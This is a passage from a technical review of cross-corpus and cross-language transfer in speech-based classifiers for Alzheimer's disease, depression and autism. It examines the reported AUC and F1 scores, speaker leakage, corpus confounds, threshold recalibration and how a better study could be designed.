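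Weak but real markers can also appear to reverse. A marker that is truly 0.2 standard deviations higher in patients would average lower in patients than in controls about one time in six in a corpus the size of Chou (47 patients and 40 controls). A stricter test would count a conflict only when the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely above zero in one corpus and entirely below zero in another.

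The share of pronouns is the most promising of the consistent markers. It was higher in the risk group in all four corpora, and the selection procedure chose it whichever corpus was held out. But the pattern may not hold in every language. *Automated Speech Markers of Alzheimer Dementia* (Pérez-Toro, Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which patients who speak Bengali used fewer pronouns than healthy speakers.

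*Cross-Linguistic Acoustic Biomarkers* calls timing features robust across five corpora in English, Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese, which seems to contradict Lu and colleagues. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each corpus and recorded which features it used. Mean pause length was among the top 20 features in four of the five. The paper does not report whether long pauses indicated impairment or health in each corpus. If the direction differed, pause length could help each classifier on its own corpus and still mislead it on another.

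### Combining the text model with selected markers

To raise the worst score, Lu and colleagues combined the text model with a small set of markers. They started from 24 core markers, ranked them by their average AUC on the three training corpora, and fitted a classifier to the best four. They then mixed the two risk scores:

combined score = α × marker score + (1 − α) × text score.

| System | Mean AUC | Worst AUC |
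|---|---|---|
| All 70 markers | 0.538 | 0.395 |
| Four selected markers | 0.629 | 0.588 |
| Text model | 0.769 | 0.520 |
| Equal mix (α = 0.50) | **0.785** | not stated |
| Mostly markers (α = 0.75) | lower than 0.785 | **0.615** |

The best average and the best worst case come from different mixes, so a developer who has to choose one mix in advance cannot have both. The improvement in the worst case is also uncertain, because its 95% interval runs from −0.004 to 0.195 and so includes zero.

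Adding the markers slightly lowered the score on Chou. This may not be a real drawback, because the text model was probably trained on descriptions by the same people. A method that relies less on their wording would lose some of that advantage.

### From English to Mandarin and back

*CogBench* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer between ADReSSo, NCMMSC and CIR-E, a new Mandarin corpus of 153 picture descriptions by 54 people in Jiangsu Province. For the two-class task, it grouped speakers with MCI with healthy speakers, whereas Lu and colleagues grouped them with speakers who have Alzheimer's disease. NCMMSC speakers with MCI are therefore negative cases in *CogBench* but positive cases in Lu and colleagues' study.

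The table gives the range of macro F1 for four small neural networks trained on audio. The last row shows the best score from giving everyone the same label.

| Training corpus | Tested on ADReSSo | Tested on NCMMSC | Tested on CIR-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADReSSo (English) | 55–63 | 26–60 | 23–53 |
| NCMMSC (Mandarin) | 32–40 | 71–87 | 45–53 |
| None (one label for all) | 34 | 41 | 41 |

Language cannot be the only obstacle, because the networks trained on NCMMSC lost 23 to 38 points when tested on CIR-E, which is also in Mandarin. Feng and colleagues suspect that the age difference between NCMMSC's healthy and impaired speakers helped the networks when they were tested within that corpus. The networks also had few patients to learn from, since the 79 Alzheimer's recordings in the training set come from only 26 people.

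Qwen2-Audio, a large audio-language model, transferred better between the two Mandarin corpora than the small networks did. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned it on NCMMSC recordings with written explanations of each diagnosis. This raised its macro F1 from 26 to 51 on the harder task of separating Alzheimer's disease, MCI and healthy speech in CIR-E, where the small networks scored 18 to 24. Fine-tuning on English recordings raised it only to 28, but those recordings had no MCI labels, so the model could not learn the third class from them.

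In *Cross-Lingual Alzheimer's Disease Speech Detection*, Wang and Wu (2026) trained a classifier on 166 ADReSSo speakers and tested it on 30 people from NCMMSC, ten with Alzheimer's disease and 20 without. Its AUC was 0.878 in English and 0.510 in Mandarin. The classifier used 60 of the 1,024 dimensions in each HuBERT embedding. Wang and Wu suspected that some of these 60 had reversed, so that values that were higher in English-speaking patients were lower in Mandarin-speaking ones.

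To find the reversed dimensions, they drew five patients and five controls from a Mandarin training pool and compared the direction of each dimension with its direction in English. They reversed the dimensions that disagreed, ran the English classifier, and repeated this with 500 random draws. The weighted average of the predictions had an AUC of 0.871. Shifting the Mandarin values toward the English averages without reversing any dimensions raised the AUC only to 0.591.

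Wang and Wu describe this as calibration with ten labelled samples, but they drew the samples 500 times from a pool of 70 labelled people. A clinic with only ten labelled recordings could make only one draw, and Wang and Wu do not report how well single draws performed. An ordinary classifier trained on all 70 people had an AUC of 0.875. The experiment therefore shows that an English classifier can be adapted to Mandarin with about as much labelled data as it takes to train a Mandarin one.

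The evidence that particular dimensions reverse is also limited. Of the 60 dimensions, 11 had the opposite direction from English in at least 70% of the draws, and 11 did in at most 30%. Because repeated draws from one pool repeat its chance differences, about six dimensions would reach the 70% mark, by a rough calculation, even if none truly differed between Mandarin-speaking patients and controls. The equal numbers of stable and reversed dimensions suggest that the English directions were mostly uninformative in Mandarin, which fits an AUC of 0.510. If the directions had consistently reversed, the AUC would have been far below 0.5.

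### When the ranking or the threshold fails

A transferred model can fail in three ways, and each needs a different repair.

A classifier may still rank speakers well on a new corpus even if all its scores shift, in which case only the threshold needs replacing. In Wang and Wu's results, the classifier trained on 70 Mandarin speakers and the recalibrated English one had almost the same AUC (0.875 and 0.871), but their accuracies were 76.7% and 86.7%. Wang and Wu attribute the difference in accuracy to the threshold, since patients made up about half of the training pool but a third of the test set. Their own threshold of 0.55 took into account the proportion of patients in the test set, which a clinic might not know.

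The ranking may instead be backwards, so that healthy people tend to get higher risk scores than patients. An AUC of 0 means that every patient scores below every control. In one of Lu and colleagues' comparisons, a classifier using four randomly chosen markers had an AUC of 0.195 on its worst corpus. Changing the threshold cannot make such a model useful, but reversing its scores raises the AUC to 1 − 0.195 = 0.805. Developers need labelled recordings from the new corpus to know whether to reverse the scores.

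When some features reverse direction in the new corpus and others do not, their effects can cancel out and leave an AUC near 0.5. Changing the threshold or reversing the score does not help in that case, so developers have to correct individual features or retrain the model.

Some published scores show that a model gave everyone the same label. In *CogBench*, two networks trained on English had a macro F1 of 23.12 on CIR-E. A rule that labels all 153 recordings as Alzheimer's disease gets exactly this score, because 46 of them are:

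½ × (2 × 46) / (2 × 46 + 107) = 0.2312.

In the opposite direction, a network trained on Mandarin scored 33.64 on ADReSSo, the score a network gets by labelling nobody as a patient. Feng and colleagues do not report AUC, so it is unclear whether these networks ranked people well and needed only a new threshold, or learned nothing that transferred.

A few labelled recordings are enough to check whether patients score higher or lower than controls on a new corpus, if the model's overall score separates the two groups well. If the true AUC is 0.2 or 0.8 and scores are roughly normally distributed, comparing the average scores of five patients and five controls gives the right direction about 97% of the time. This falls to about 81% for an AUC of 0.65, and to 68% for a single feature that differs by 0.3 standard deviations between the groups. Correcting the directions of 60 features using ten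 people would therefore introduce many mistakes.

Choosing a threshold takes more data. With five patients, measured sensitivity can only be a multiple of 20%, so a developer cannot tell whether a threshold finds 80% or 90% of patients in general. Retraining part of the model on the new corpus is also unreliable. When Feng and colleagues retrained only the last layer of their networks this way, macro F1 rose in three of eight cases and fell in five.

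*Language Orthogonalization of Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Parkinson's Detection* (2026) tests threshold transfer directly, though for Parkinson's disease rather than Alzheimer's. The researchers used only the training languages to choose thresholds meant to reach a target sensitivity. With ordinary features, sensitivity in the new language was consistently below the target. Removing language information from the features let them set usable thresholds without data from any patients who spoke the new language.

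Unlabelled recordings are easier to collect than labelled ones, and *Robust Cross-Domain Speech-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection via Iterative Adversarial Self-Training* (Sun, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) reports that adapting a model to them improved detection across corpora. Such recordings can show that all the scores have shifted, but they cannot confirm on their own whether the patients have the high scores or the low ones.

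### Evidence that some signs transfer

The best evidence for interpretable markers comes from Pérez-Toro and colleagues. They trained classifiers only on English speakers from Pitt and tested them on 47 patients and 47 controls from a memory clinic in Chile. The Spanish data are original recordings, not translations. Both groups described the Cookie Theft picture, and the researchers matched patients and controls by age, sex and education.

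| Features | AUC, English | AUC, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Speech timing | 0.79 | **0.75** |
| Word choice and meaning | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Both | **0.88** | 0.65 |

Performance with the timing features dropped only slightly. The estimate of 0.75 has an interval of about 0.65 to 0.85. Background noise specific to Pitt could not have produced this result in Chile. Adding word-choice features improved performance in English but reduced it in Spanish, so choosing a model by its English score would have selected the wrong one for Chile.

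Two details weaken the result. The researchers chose the number and depth of their model's decision trees by AUC in both languages, so the Spanish test data influenced the choice. The success of the timing features also depends partly on the classifier, since their AUC in Spanish was at most 0.458 with another standard classifier, a support vector machine.

The 2023 ADReSS-M challenge, which hid the test labels from the teams, also provides favourable evidence. The winning team combined acoustic features with measures of disfluency and classified 40 of the 46 Greek speakers correctly (87.0%, interval 74% to 94%). Luz and colleagues report that the team's disfluency measures transferred better than its acoustic ones. Another entry correctly identified 22 of the 24 controls but only 16 of the 22 patients. These teams could train on eight Greek recordings. The Greek patients were older than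 the controls, so age may have contributed to the scores.

A transfer test between two English corpora improves on most of FEND's English tests on Alzheimer's corpora if the two contain different people. *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.745 for a speech model trained on the original Pitt recordings and tested on the Lu corpus. This is presumably the small English corpus of that name, since the Mandarin one has no healthy speakers. Models trained on ADReSS and ADReSSo, whose audio the organisers had cleaned, did better when the researchers also cleaned the Lu recordings. Transfer can therefore depend on audio processing even when the language and picture stay the same.

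### Multilingual scores and unseen languages

Shakeri and colleagues split the data for each language in MultiConAD into training and test sets, so their multilingual models had trained on every language they were tested on. Their results therefore show whether pooling languages helps, but not whether a model transfers to a new language.

The F1 of 82% in *Multilingual Detection of Alzheimer's Disease from Speech* also comes from a model trained on all four test languages: English, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. In separate tests, the researchers held out one language at a time, using transcripts and XLM-R. The last column below gives the patient-class F1 that labelling everyone a patient would achieve on the full datasets.

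| Test language | Origin of the transcripts | F1, trained on this language | F1, language held out | F1, everyone a patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Pitt | 85 | 76 | 72 |
| Arabic | Translated from Pitt | 82 | 71 | 72 |
| Hindi | Translated from Pitt | 82 | 61 | 77 |
| Chinese | Original, patients only | — | 96 | 100 |

The translated transcripts add no new patients. When English was the held-out language, the training data included Arabic and Hindi versions of Pitt transcripts. The researchers say they kept training and test participants separate, but they do not explain how they did so for these tests.

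The Chinese speech is original, but everyone in the dataset has dementia. Labelling every speaker a patient would have given an F1 of 100%, and the tested model's F1 of 96% means it found about 92% of the patients. Its false-alarm rate among healthy Chinese speakers is unknown. If F1 refers to the patient class, the held-out Arabic and Hindi scores are also no higher than labelling everyone a patient would give. These results provide little evidence that the model can screen speakers of a new language.

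Girish, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Synergizing Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Alzheimer Detection*, ran a better test with original recordings in English, Spanish, Mandarin and Greek. A classifier using the multilingual speech model mHuBERT was 95.7% accurate when trained on all four languages, but 66.4% accurate on languages left out of training. The researchers then built ORBIT, a system that combines speech with text and is trained to discard information that identifies the language. Its accuracy on languages left out of training was 87.0% with the best pair of foundation models, and 74.5% when it was not trained to discard language information.

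All 20 pairs of speech and text models scored between 82% and 87%, so the improvement does not depend on a lucky choice of models. But each figure is an average over two held-out languages, and Girish and colleagues do not give the lower of the two scores. They also used only one source of recordings per language, so the clinic and equipment always changed with the language. The task also differed in the Spanish corpus, where participants read aloud instead of describing a picture.

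## Training on one depression or autism corpus and testing on another

Speech models for depression and autism transfer to new corpora less reliably than those for Alzheimer's disease. In most published tests on a corpus left out of training, the depression and autism models do about as well as guessing. Many papers that report better "cross-language" results used some of the test corpus in training.

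### The first tests on depression

In *Cross-corpus depression prediction from speech*, Mitra, Shriberg and colleagues (2015) trained models on German speech from the 2014 AVEC challenge. They tested the models on conversations that patients in a US hospital had with a clinician, first on admission for suicide risk and again on release. Some models' scores correlated with HAM-D, a depression scale that clinicians complete, and with whether the conversation was the first or second. The test was demanding because the language, setting and equipment all changed. But scores can correlate with HAM-D even if they rank patients only roughly, and when researchers try several models, some may correlate by chance.

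In *Cross-Cultural Depression Recognition from Vocal Biomarkers*, Alghowinem, Goecke and colleagues (2016) classified people as depressed or not, using recordings of 60 Australians, 38 Americans and 32 Germans. Half of each corpus had severe depression and half had few or no symptoms, which makes the task easier than screening, where many people have symptoms between these extremes.

| Training data | People tested | Balanced accuracy |
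|---|---|---|
| Other Australians | Australians | 83.3% |
| Other Americans | Americans | 81.6% |
| Other Germans | Germans | 96.9% |
| Everyone else in all three corpora | All three groups | 74.6% |
| Americans and Germans | Australians | 58.3% |
| Australians and Germans | Americans | 55.3% |
| Australians and Americans | Germans | 50.0% |

Even the best result on a held-out corpus, 35 of 60 Australians classified correctly, has a 95% interval of 46% to 70%. A model trained only on the Germans scored 39.8% on the other two groups, which is worse than guessing.

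Alghowinem and colleagues conclude that training data should be varied, but their results give that advice limited support. The three separate models classified 112 of the 130 people correctly and the pooled model 97, so pooling lowered accuracy for the same people. The pooled model did better than the models tested on a corpus left out of their training, probably because its training data included other people from each test person's corpus.

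### How pooling rewards a model for recognising the corpus

If the share of depressed people differs between corpora, a model can score well in a pooled test by identifying which corpus a recording came from. *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling, 2026) measured this effect in five corpora with 590 speakers of English, Mandarin and Italian. The share of depressed people ranged from 11% in one Mandarin corpus to 52% in the Italian corpus Androids.

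They considered a rule that gives each person a risk score equal to the share of depressed people in that person's corpus. If corpus j has P_j depressed people, N_j others and a depressed share of p_j, and P and N are the overall totals, the AUC of this rule is

AUC_corpus = [Σ P_j N_k over pairs with p_j > p_k + ½ Σ P_j N_k over pairs with p_j = p_k] / (P × N).

For example, the rule ranks each of the 58 people with depression in Androids above all 386 people without depression in the other four corpora, and ties them with the 54 people without depression in Androids. Over all 66,000 pairs of one person with depression and one without, the rule has an AUC of 0.697 without using any speech.

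Polak and colleagues then tested six kinds of speech features. In pooled cross-validation, with no speaker in both training and test data, AUC ranged from 0.629 to 0.725. Only one of the six, the multilingual model XLS-R, beat the corpus-only rule. When the researchers held out each corpus in turn, AUC fell to between 0.434 and 0.475. XLS-R had the highest pooled AUC but the lowest held-out AUC, so a developer choosing features by pooled AUC would have picked the ones that transferred worst.

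A simple classifier identified the corpus with at least 97.5% accuracy from each of the six feature sets. To test how much this affected the results, Polak and colleagues removed people until about 19% were depressed in every corpus. For WavLM-Base features, the gap between pooled and held-out AUC shrank from 0.206 to 0.023. Removing a similar number of people without changing the proportions left the gap at 0.209.

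A second experiment suggests a smaller effect. The researchers shuffled the depression labels within each corpus, so that only corpus membership could predict them. The pooled score was then 0.060 higher than the held-out score, averaged over four models. Differences in the share of depressed people could therefore explain between about a quarter and nearly all of the original gap. They cannot explain Alghowinem and colleagues' pooled result, because half the people in each of that study's corpora were depressed.

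### From English to Mandarin and from Mandarin to English

Pattanayak and colleagues, whose leakage experiment is described above, mainly studied transfer between E-DAIC (English) and MODMA (Mandarin). They took embeddings from the middle layers of two frozen models, WavLM-Base-Plus (12 layers) and WavLM-Large (24 layers). They trained classifiers on one language or both, then tested them on 23 English and 10 Mandarin speakers who were not in the training data.

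They also built CLeaD, a small network meant to bring the two languages together. It turns each three-second segment into 128 numbers, z, and learns to give segments with the same label similar numbers, even if one is English and the other Mandarin. For segment i, this contrastive part of the training loss is

L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p in P(i)} log [exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_{a ≠ i} exp(z_i · z_a / τ)],

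where P(i) contains the other segments in the training batch with the same label, a runs over all the other segments, and τ is 0.1. The loss is low when segments with the same label are close together and the rest are far away. CLeaD gives this loss and an ordinary classification loss equal weight.

The table shows the F1 of the depressed class for models trained on only one language, using layer 6 of Base-Plus and layer 12 of Large.

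| Classifier | English to Mandarin, Base-Plus | English to Mandarin, Large | Mandarin to English, Base-Plus | Mandarin to English, Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.213 | 0.121 | 0.408 | 0.521 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.236 | 0.060 | 0.420 | 0.475 |
| Recurrent network | 0.545 | 0.714 | 0.182 | 0.000 |
| CLeaD | 0.332 | 0.028 | 0.505 | 0.388 |
| CLeaD without the contrastive loss | 0.206 | 0.054 | 0.484 | 0.445 |

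Labelling everyone depressed would score about 0.67 on the ten Mandarin speakers, five of whom are depressed, and about 0.41 on the English speakers. Transfer to Mandarin failed almost completely. With Base-Plus, the two linear classifiers found none of the five depressed speakers, and CLeaD found one. The recurrent network scored 0.714, but it did so by labelling nine of the ten speakers depressed. In several cases, transfer to English scored somewhat better than labelling everyone depressed.

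The recurrent network's scores are not comparable with the others. In Mandarin, the Base-Plus version found three of the five depressed people and raised three false alarms, which gives an F1 of 6/11, or 0.545. Its scores therefore seem to be calculated per person, while the others in the table are calculated per segment.

Pattanayak and colleagues do not report AUC for these tests, so it is unclear whether the English-trained classifiers ranked Mandarin speakers correctly and only needed a lower threshold. They do report AUCs for classifiers trained on both languages. For logistic regression on Mandarin segments, these range from 0.49 to 0.54 across four layers, so adding Mandarin training speakers did not produce a useful ranking of those ten people.

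The effect of model size on transfer is still uncertain, although the paper concludes that the larger model transfers worse to Mandarin. For CLeaD trained on both languages, the 95% intervals are 0.462 to 0.513 for Base-Plus and 0.184 to 0.236 for Large. These intervals are so narrow that they were probably computed as if segments from the same person were independent. When the researchers instead left out each of the 52 Mandarin speakers in turn, Large scored higher than Base-Plus with CLeaD (0.691 against 0.640) and lower with a support vector machine (0.650 against 0.762). Large also did better in English with both linear classifiers trained on Mandarin.

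The evidence for contrastive alignment comes mainly from the same leave-one-speaker-out test. With Base-Plus, F1 was 0.640 with the contrastive loss and 0.622 without it. Of the 52 people in the test, 23 were depressed, so a score of 0.640 means that CLeaD correctly identified 16 of them, with 11 false alarms. The score of 0.622 most likely means 14 correct detections and 8 false alarms, so the contrastive loss seems to have added two correct detections and three false alarms. The support vector machine also correctly identified 16, with only 3 false alarms.

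### Does the distance between languages explain the failures?

Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words, which might hide pitch changes caused by depression. Tao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior*, argue that models transfer between European languages but fail between tonal and non-tonal ones. They cite an English-trained model that was 48.7% accurate on Mandarin speech.

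A test between two European languages gave a better result. In *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis*, Gonzalez-Machorro, Reichel and colleagues (2025) used English recordings from the general population and German recordings of people with multiple sclerosis. Their models detected depressive mood in the German speakers with a balanced accuracy of 66%. The models could not have reached this score merely by recognising multiple sclerosis, because all the German speakers had it.

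Alghowinem and colleagues' models failed when they were trained on English and tested on German, or the reverse. Models trained on Australians and Germans also failed on Americans, so including English speakers in the training data was not enough. Differences in recording conditions, interview style and choice of participants are likely obstacles too.

### Adapting to a corpus or never using it

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-linguistic depression detection method based on speech data*, report much higher scores of 88.7% on DAIC-WOZ (English) and 81.1% on MODMA (Chinese). Their Deep Covariance Alignment Network learns from English speech and adjusts its features so that they vary together in the same way in both languages. They first reduced the audio to 1,000 samples per second, which keeps only frequencies below 500 hertz. That range includes the pitch of most voices but little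 of the detail that distinguishes vowels and consonants.

According to Pattanayak and colleagues, Qin and colleagues split the data by sample rather than by speaker, so recordings of the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. These scores are therefore not evidence that the model transfers to new people. Even with a split by speaker, the method would not show how a model performs on an unseen corpus, because aligning the features requires Chinese recordings.

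How much developers use from the second corpus determines what a good score means:

| Used from the second corpus | Example | What a good score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Polak and colleagues' held-out corpora | A finished model works in a new setting |
| Recordings without labels | Alghowinem and colleagues' scaling of features | A model works after a clinic has collected recordings |
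| Labelled recordings of other people | Pattanayak and colleagues' training on both languages | A model works after a clinic has also diagnosed some speakers |
| A whole labelled training set, with no earlier model | Tao and colleagues' training on MODMA | The same method can produce a model in another language |

Alghowinem and colleagues scaled each feature to its range within each corpus, including the test corpus. This should have reduced the effect of differences in equipment, but their models still failed. Scaling this way also requires a batch of recordings, which a clinic does not have when it sees its first patient.

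Aligning unlabelled recordings from two corpora can introduce an error if the corpora have different shares of patients. Suppose depressed people average one unit higher on some feature. If half the people in the first corpus and a tenth of those in the second are depressed, the corpus averages will differ by 0.4 units even with identical microphones. A method that removes this difference by raising every value in the second corpus by 0.4 will make the model flag too many healthy people.

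A claim of generalisation does not always mean that a model was trained on one corpus and tested on another. Tao and colleagues describe "strong cross-linguistic generalizability" because their method, originally developed on Italian, reached an F1 of up to 89.6% after they trained it on Mandarin speech. They did not test a model trained on one language on the other. *Multimodal Domain Generalization for Depression Detection* treats each patient as a separate domain, so a new domain is a new patient, who can come from the same corpus.

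### Autism in Finnish, French and Slovak

Kakouros and Myllylä (2026), in *Classification of Autistic and Non-Autistic Children's Speech*, used 88 standard acoustic measurements of speech from 87 children. They never put the same child's speech in both the training and test data, but they appear to have calculated the scores per utterance rather than per child. The last column below gives the accuracy of labelling every utterance autistic.

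| Language | Autistic children | Other children | Accuracy, trained on this language | Accuracy, language held out | Accuracy, everything autistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 6 | 6 | 84% | 68% | 84% |
| French | 6 | 3 | 68% | 28% | 57% |
| Slovak | 37 | 29 | 63% | 56% | 56% |

A model trained and tested on all three languages together had an accuracy of 61%, about the same as the 62% from labelling everything autistic. The 84% accuracy on Finnish is also no higher than this simple rule would give. The Slovak estimate is the most reliable because it comes from far more children, and there the model was seven percentage points more accurate than the rule.

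Accuracy and F1 together give approximate error rates for each held-out language. The model tested on Slovak labelled about 90% of utterances by autistic children as autistic, but it did the same for about 90% of the other utterances, so its balanced accuracy was close to 50%. The model tested on Finnish had a balanced accuracy of about 65%, although its ordinary accuracy was well below what it would have been if every utterance had been labelled autistic.

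The French result is far below chance. The model labelled about 95% of the non-autistic children's utterances as autistic and missed more than half of the autistic children's utterances. Reversing its answers would have given 72% accuracy. Some measurements may therefore differ between autistic and non-autistic children in one direction in French and in the opposite direction in the other two languages, as Lu and colleagues suspected for signs of Alzheimer's disease.

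The recording sites are another possible explanation. The autistic French speakers talked in therapy groups in Geneva and Orbe, while the three controls took part in a discussion in Lausanne. In Finland, the autistic boys were in a hospital programme and the controls at a school. Differences between rooms or conversations could help a model classify speakers in one language but cause errors in another. Kakouros and Myllylä also noticed that the autistic Finnish boys spoke more expressively, perhaps because they knew the clinician.

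Pitch was among the most important measurements in all three languages, but the importance ranking does not show whether autistic children had higher or lower pitch in each, so it cannot establish that pitch is a shared sign of autism.

### Rhythm and intonation in English and Cantonese

In *Cross-linguistic patterns of speech prosodic differences in autism*, Lau, Patel and colleagues (2022) analysed speech from 66 English and 48 Cantonese speakers who all told the story of the same wordless picture book. Half the speakers in each language were autistic. They measured rhythm from changes in loudness over time and intonation from the rise and fall of pitch.

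| Features | AUC, English | AUC, Cantonese | AUC, both languages pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | 0.900 | 0.962 | 0.886 |
| Intonation | 0.695 | 0.620 | 0.559 |

Rhythm is the best candidate for a sign of autism shared by English and Cantonese. Recognising the language could not have helped the pooled model, because half the speakers of each language were autistic. But the training data always included other speakers of the test language, so the result does not show that a model trained only on English would work in Cantonese. Echo can also smooth the changes in loudness, so a test on recordings from another site would be especially useful.

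The intonation result may partly reflect sex, since men usually have lower voices. In the English sample, 29 of the 33 autistic speakers were male, compared with 15 of the 33 non-autistic speakers. Flagging every male in that sample would give an AUC of 0.71, slightly above the 0.695 for intonation. The Cantonese groups were more evenly matched, and intonation did not distinguish them significantly better than chance. Lau and colleagues report that a further analysis ruled out sex and age as explanations. They suggest instead that long practice with a tonal language may reduce differences in intonation.

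### When only the task or the language changes

*Vocal markers of autism* (Rybner et al., 2022) compared a change of task with a change of language. It used recordings of 51 Danish boys (24 autistic), who both retold stories and described short videos, and 81 boys in the United States (50 autistic), who retold stories in English. The researchers removed background noise and echo, then trained a separate model for each set of recordings.

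| Test | F1 |
|---|---|
| New children, same task and language | 0.59 to 0.89 |
| Same Danish children, other task | 0.60 and 0.66 |
| New children, same kind of task, other language | 0.40 and 0.45 |

The scores for a new task may be too high, because the training data included the same children's voices. In the transfer between Danish and English, a model sometimes missed every autistic child. Restricting that test to children of similar ages did not help. The Danish and English recordings came from different studies, so the lower scores do not measure the effect of language alone.

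Other researchers have recorded one task in several languages. *Typicality and Emotion in the Voice of Children with Autism Spectrum Condition* (Marchi, Schuller and Baron-Cohen, 2015) used prompted phrases in English, Swedish and Hebrew, recorded from autistic and non-autistic children under the same conditions. *Towards Cross-lingual Automatic Diagnosis of Autism Spectrum Condition in Children's Voices* (Schmitt, Marchi and colleagues) extended the tests to four databases. Rybner and colleagues describe the results as inconsistent and low.

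### Why autism models transfer so poorly

It is unclear whether autism models transfer worse than depression models, since both often perform at chance on a held-out corpus. Autism has fewer corpora, however, and its speech signs are less consistent. FEND includes only two autism corpora, one French and one Dutch, which also use different speaking tasks. Transfer between them was so weak that Dong and colleagues left it out of their chart.

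The speakers' ages also differ. The Finnish and French boys were 11 to 13 years old, an age at which some boys' voices are changing, while the Slovak children were 6 to 12 and Lau and colleagues' speakers were 6 to 35. Age can affect even speech tools that do not try to detect autism. *Use of Automation Technologies and Data Mining in Speech Recognition for Autism* (Mao and Zhu, 2026) reports that LENA, a system that records children's surroundings and identifies who is speaking, can fall below 50% accuracy for children aged five or older.

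### A design that separates language from task

Researchers could separate the effects of language and task with recordings of two tasks in each of two languages. They would train a model on one combination and test it on new children in all four:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Language A** | Training combination | Only the task changes |
| **Language B** | Only the language changes | Both change |

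Some combinations may be harder than others even for a model trained on them. For each language l and task t, researchers should therefore also train a model on other children from that combination. Let W(l, t) be its AUC and T(l, t) the AUC of the transferred model on the same test children. The loss from transfer is

D(l, t) = W(l, t) − T(l, t).

D(A, 2) is the loss from changing the task, D(B, 1) is the loss from changing the language, and D(B, 2) is the loss from changing both. The interaction, D(B, 2) − D(A, 2) − D(B, 1), is positive when the combined loss is larger than the sum of the separate losses.

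Suppose that models trained and tested on the same combination of task and language always have an AUC of 0.85. A model tested on a different combination has an AUC of 0.80 when only the task changes, 0.65 when only the language changes and 0.60 when both change. The new task then lowers the AUC by 0.05 and the new language by 0.20, with no interaction between them. A study that changes both at once, as with FEND's French and Dutch corpora, would show only the total loss of 0.25, not how much of it came from the task and how much from the language.

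Rybner and colleagues have recordings for three of the four combinations of language and task, missing only English-speaking children describing videos. Lau and colleagues could train on their existing recordings of English speakers and test on those of Cantonese speakers to measure how much performance drops when the language changes. For depression, all four combinations exist, because Androids (Italian) and MODMA (Mandarin) both contain reading and interviews.

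In all of these corpora, a change of language also means a change of country, clinic and equipment. New recordings should come from at least two clinics per language, all using the same equipment and diagnostic method, so that researchers can first measure how much performance drops between clinics that share a language. Each clinic should record autistic and other children in the same rooms and match the two groups by age and sex. Each child can do both tasks, which makes the comparison of tasks more precise, but no child can have recordings in both the training and test sets.

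Such a study would have to be much larger than the existing ones. With 100 autistic and 100 non-autistic children per language, and a true AUC near 0.75 in both languages, the difference between the AUCs would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.10. The Slovak corpus, the largest in Kakouros and Myllylä's study, has 66 children in total.

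## Reviews of the published studies

Any errors in the scores that a review collects carry over into its conclusions. Moëll, Sand Aronsson and colleagues (2025) rated speech methods in 91 articles on a scale from 0 to 10, based on the accuracy their developers reported. Other reviewers have examined how researchers obtained such accuracy scores and found that many papers do not give enough detail to judge.

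### Sixty-six papers on DAIC-WOZ

Danylenko and Unold searched for papers, up to September 2025, that used DAIC-WOZ to predict a person's PHQ-8 score rather than a yes-or-no label. The search returned 536 records, and 66 papers met the entry criteria. They then checked each paper for clear explanations of its data preparation, data partition, model, training and choice of final model. Five papers included all five explanations, and six included none.

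| Finding | Papers (of 66) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Documented well enough to reproduce | 5 | 7.6% |
| Released code | 10 | 15.2% |
| Reported a result on a held-out test set | 20 | 30.3% |
| Did not say which set the result came from | 8 | 12.1% |
| Relied on a single run | 54 | 81.8% |
| Had speaker leakage | at least 6 | 9.1% |
| Leakage unclear | 16 | 24.2% |
| Used the interviewer's turns as input | 28 | 42.4% |
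| Use of interviewer's turns unclear | 17 | 25.8% |

Danylenko and Unold write that the 46 papers without a test result used only the validation set. Eight of the 46 do not name the set they used, so the number could be as low as 38. They also write in the discussion that 30.3% of the papers (20) relied only on validation data, but their results section lists those 20 as the papers with a test result.

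The faults also overlap. Only four of the 66 papers both repeated their experiment and reported a test result, according to the lists behind these counts, and all four used the interviewer's turns, which can reveal the label.

The five well-documented papers all used the official partition. Their mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and the real score, ranged from 3.66 to 5.42 points on the test set, on the PHQ-8's scale of 0 to 24. Danylenko and Unold compare these errors with the standard deviation of the scores, about 5.5 to 6.6 points, but a fairer comparison is the error from giving everyone the average score, which was 5.15 points on their own test set. An error of 5.42 is therefore no evidence that a model can predict the scores, while an error of 3.66 would be evidence if that model's input had not included the interviewer's prompts.

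These percentages apply to severity estimation on one corpus. The search also required papers to mention mean absolute error, so it missed those that only classify people as depressed or not. The entry criteria were strict. Outsiders could not check the 61 papers that failed, but a badly documented paper may still have a correct result.

### A model that did worse than the mean

Danylenko and Unold also ran a leakage experiment on DAIC-WOZ. They set aside 20% of the participants as a test set and used five-fold cross-validation on the rest, repeated five times. They divided the recordings by participant in one version and by utterance in the other, where the same person could be in both the training and validation data.

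They measured performance with R², which compares a model's squared errors with those of a constant guess:

R² = 1 − Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is a real score, ŷ the predicted score and ȳ the average real score in the set being tested. A perfect model scores 1. A model that does worse than guessing ȳ for everyone has a negative score.

| Input | Validation, no leakage | Validation, leakage | Test, no leakage | Test, leakage |
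|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | −0.248 | **0.256** | −0.058 | −0.250 |
| Text | −0.236 | −0.045 | — | — |
| Both | −0.308 | **0.123** | −0.147 | −0.224 |

The audio model seemed to explain about a quarter of the variation in scores with leakage, but none without it. Leakage had a smaller effect on the text model and made no difference to its test results.

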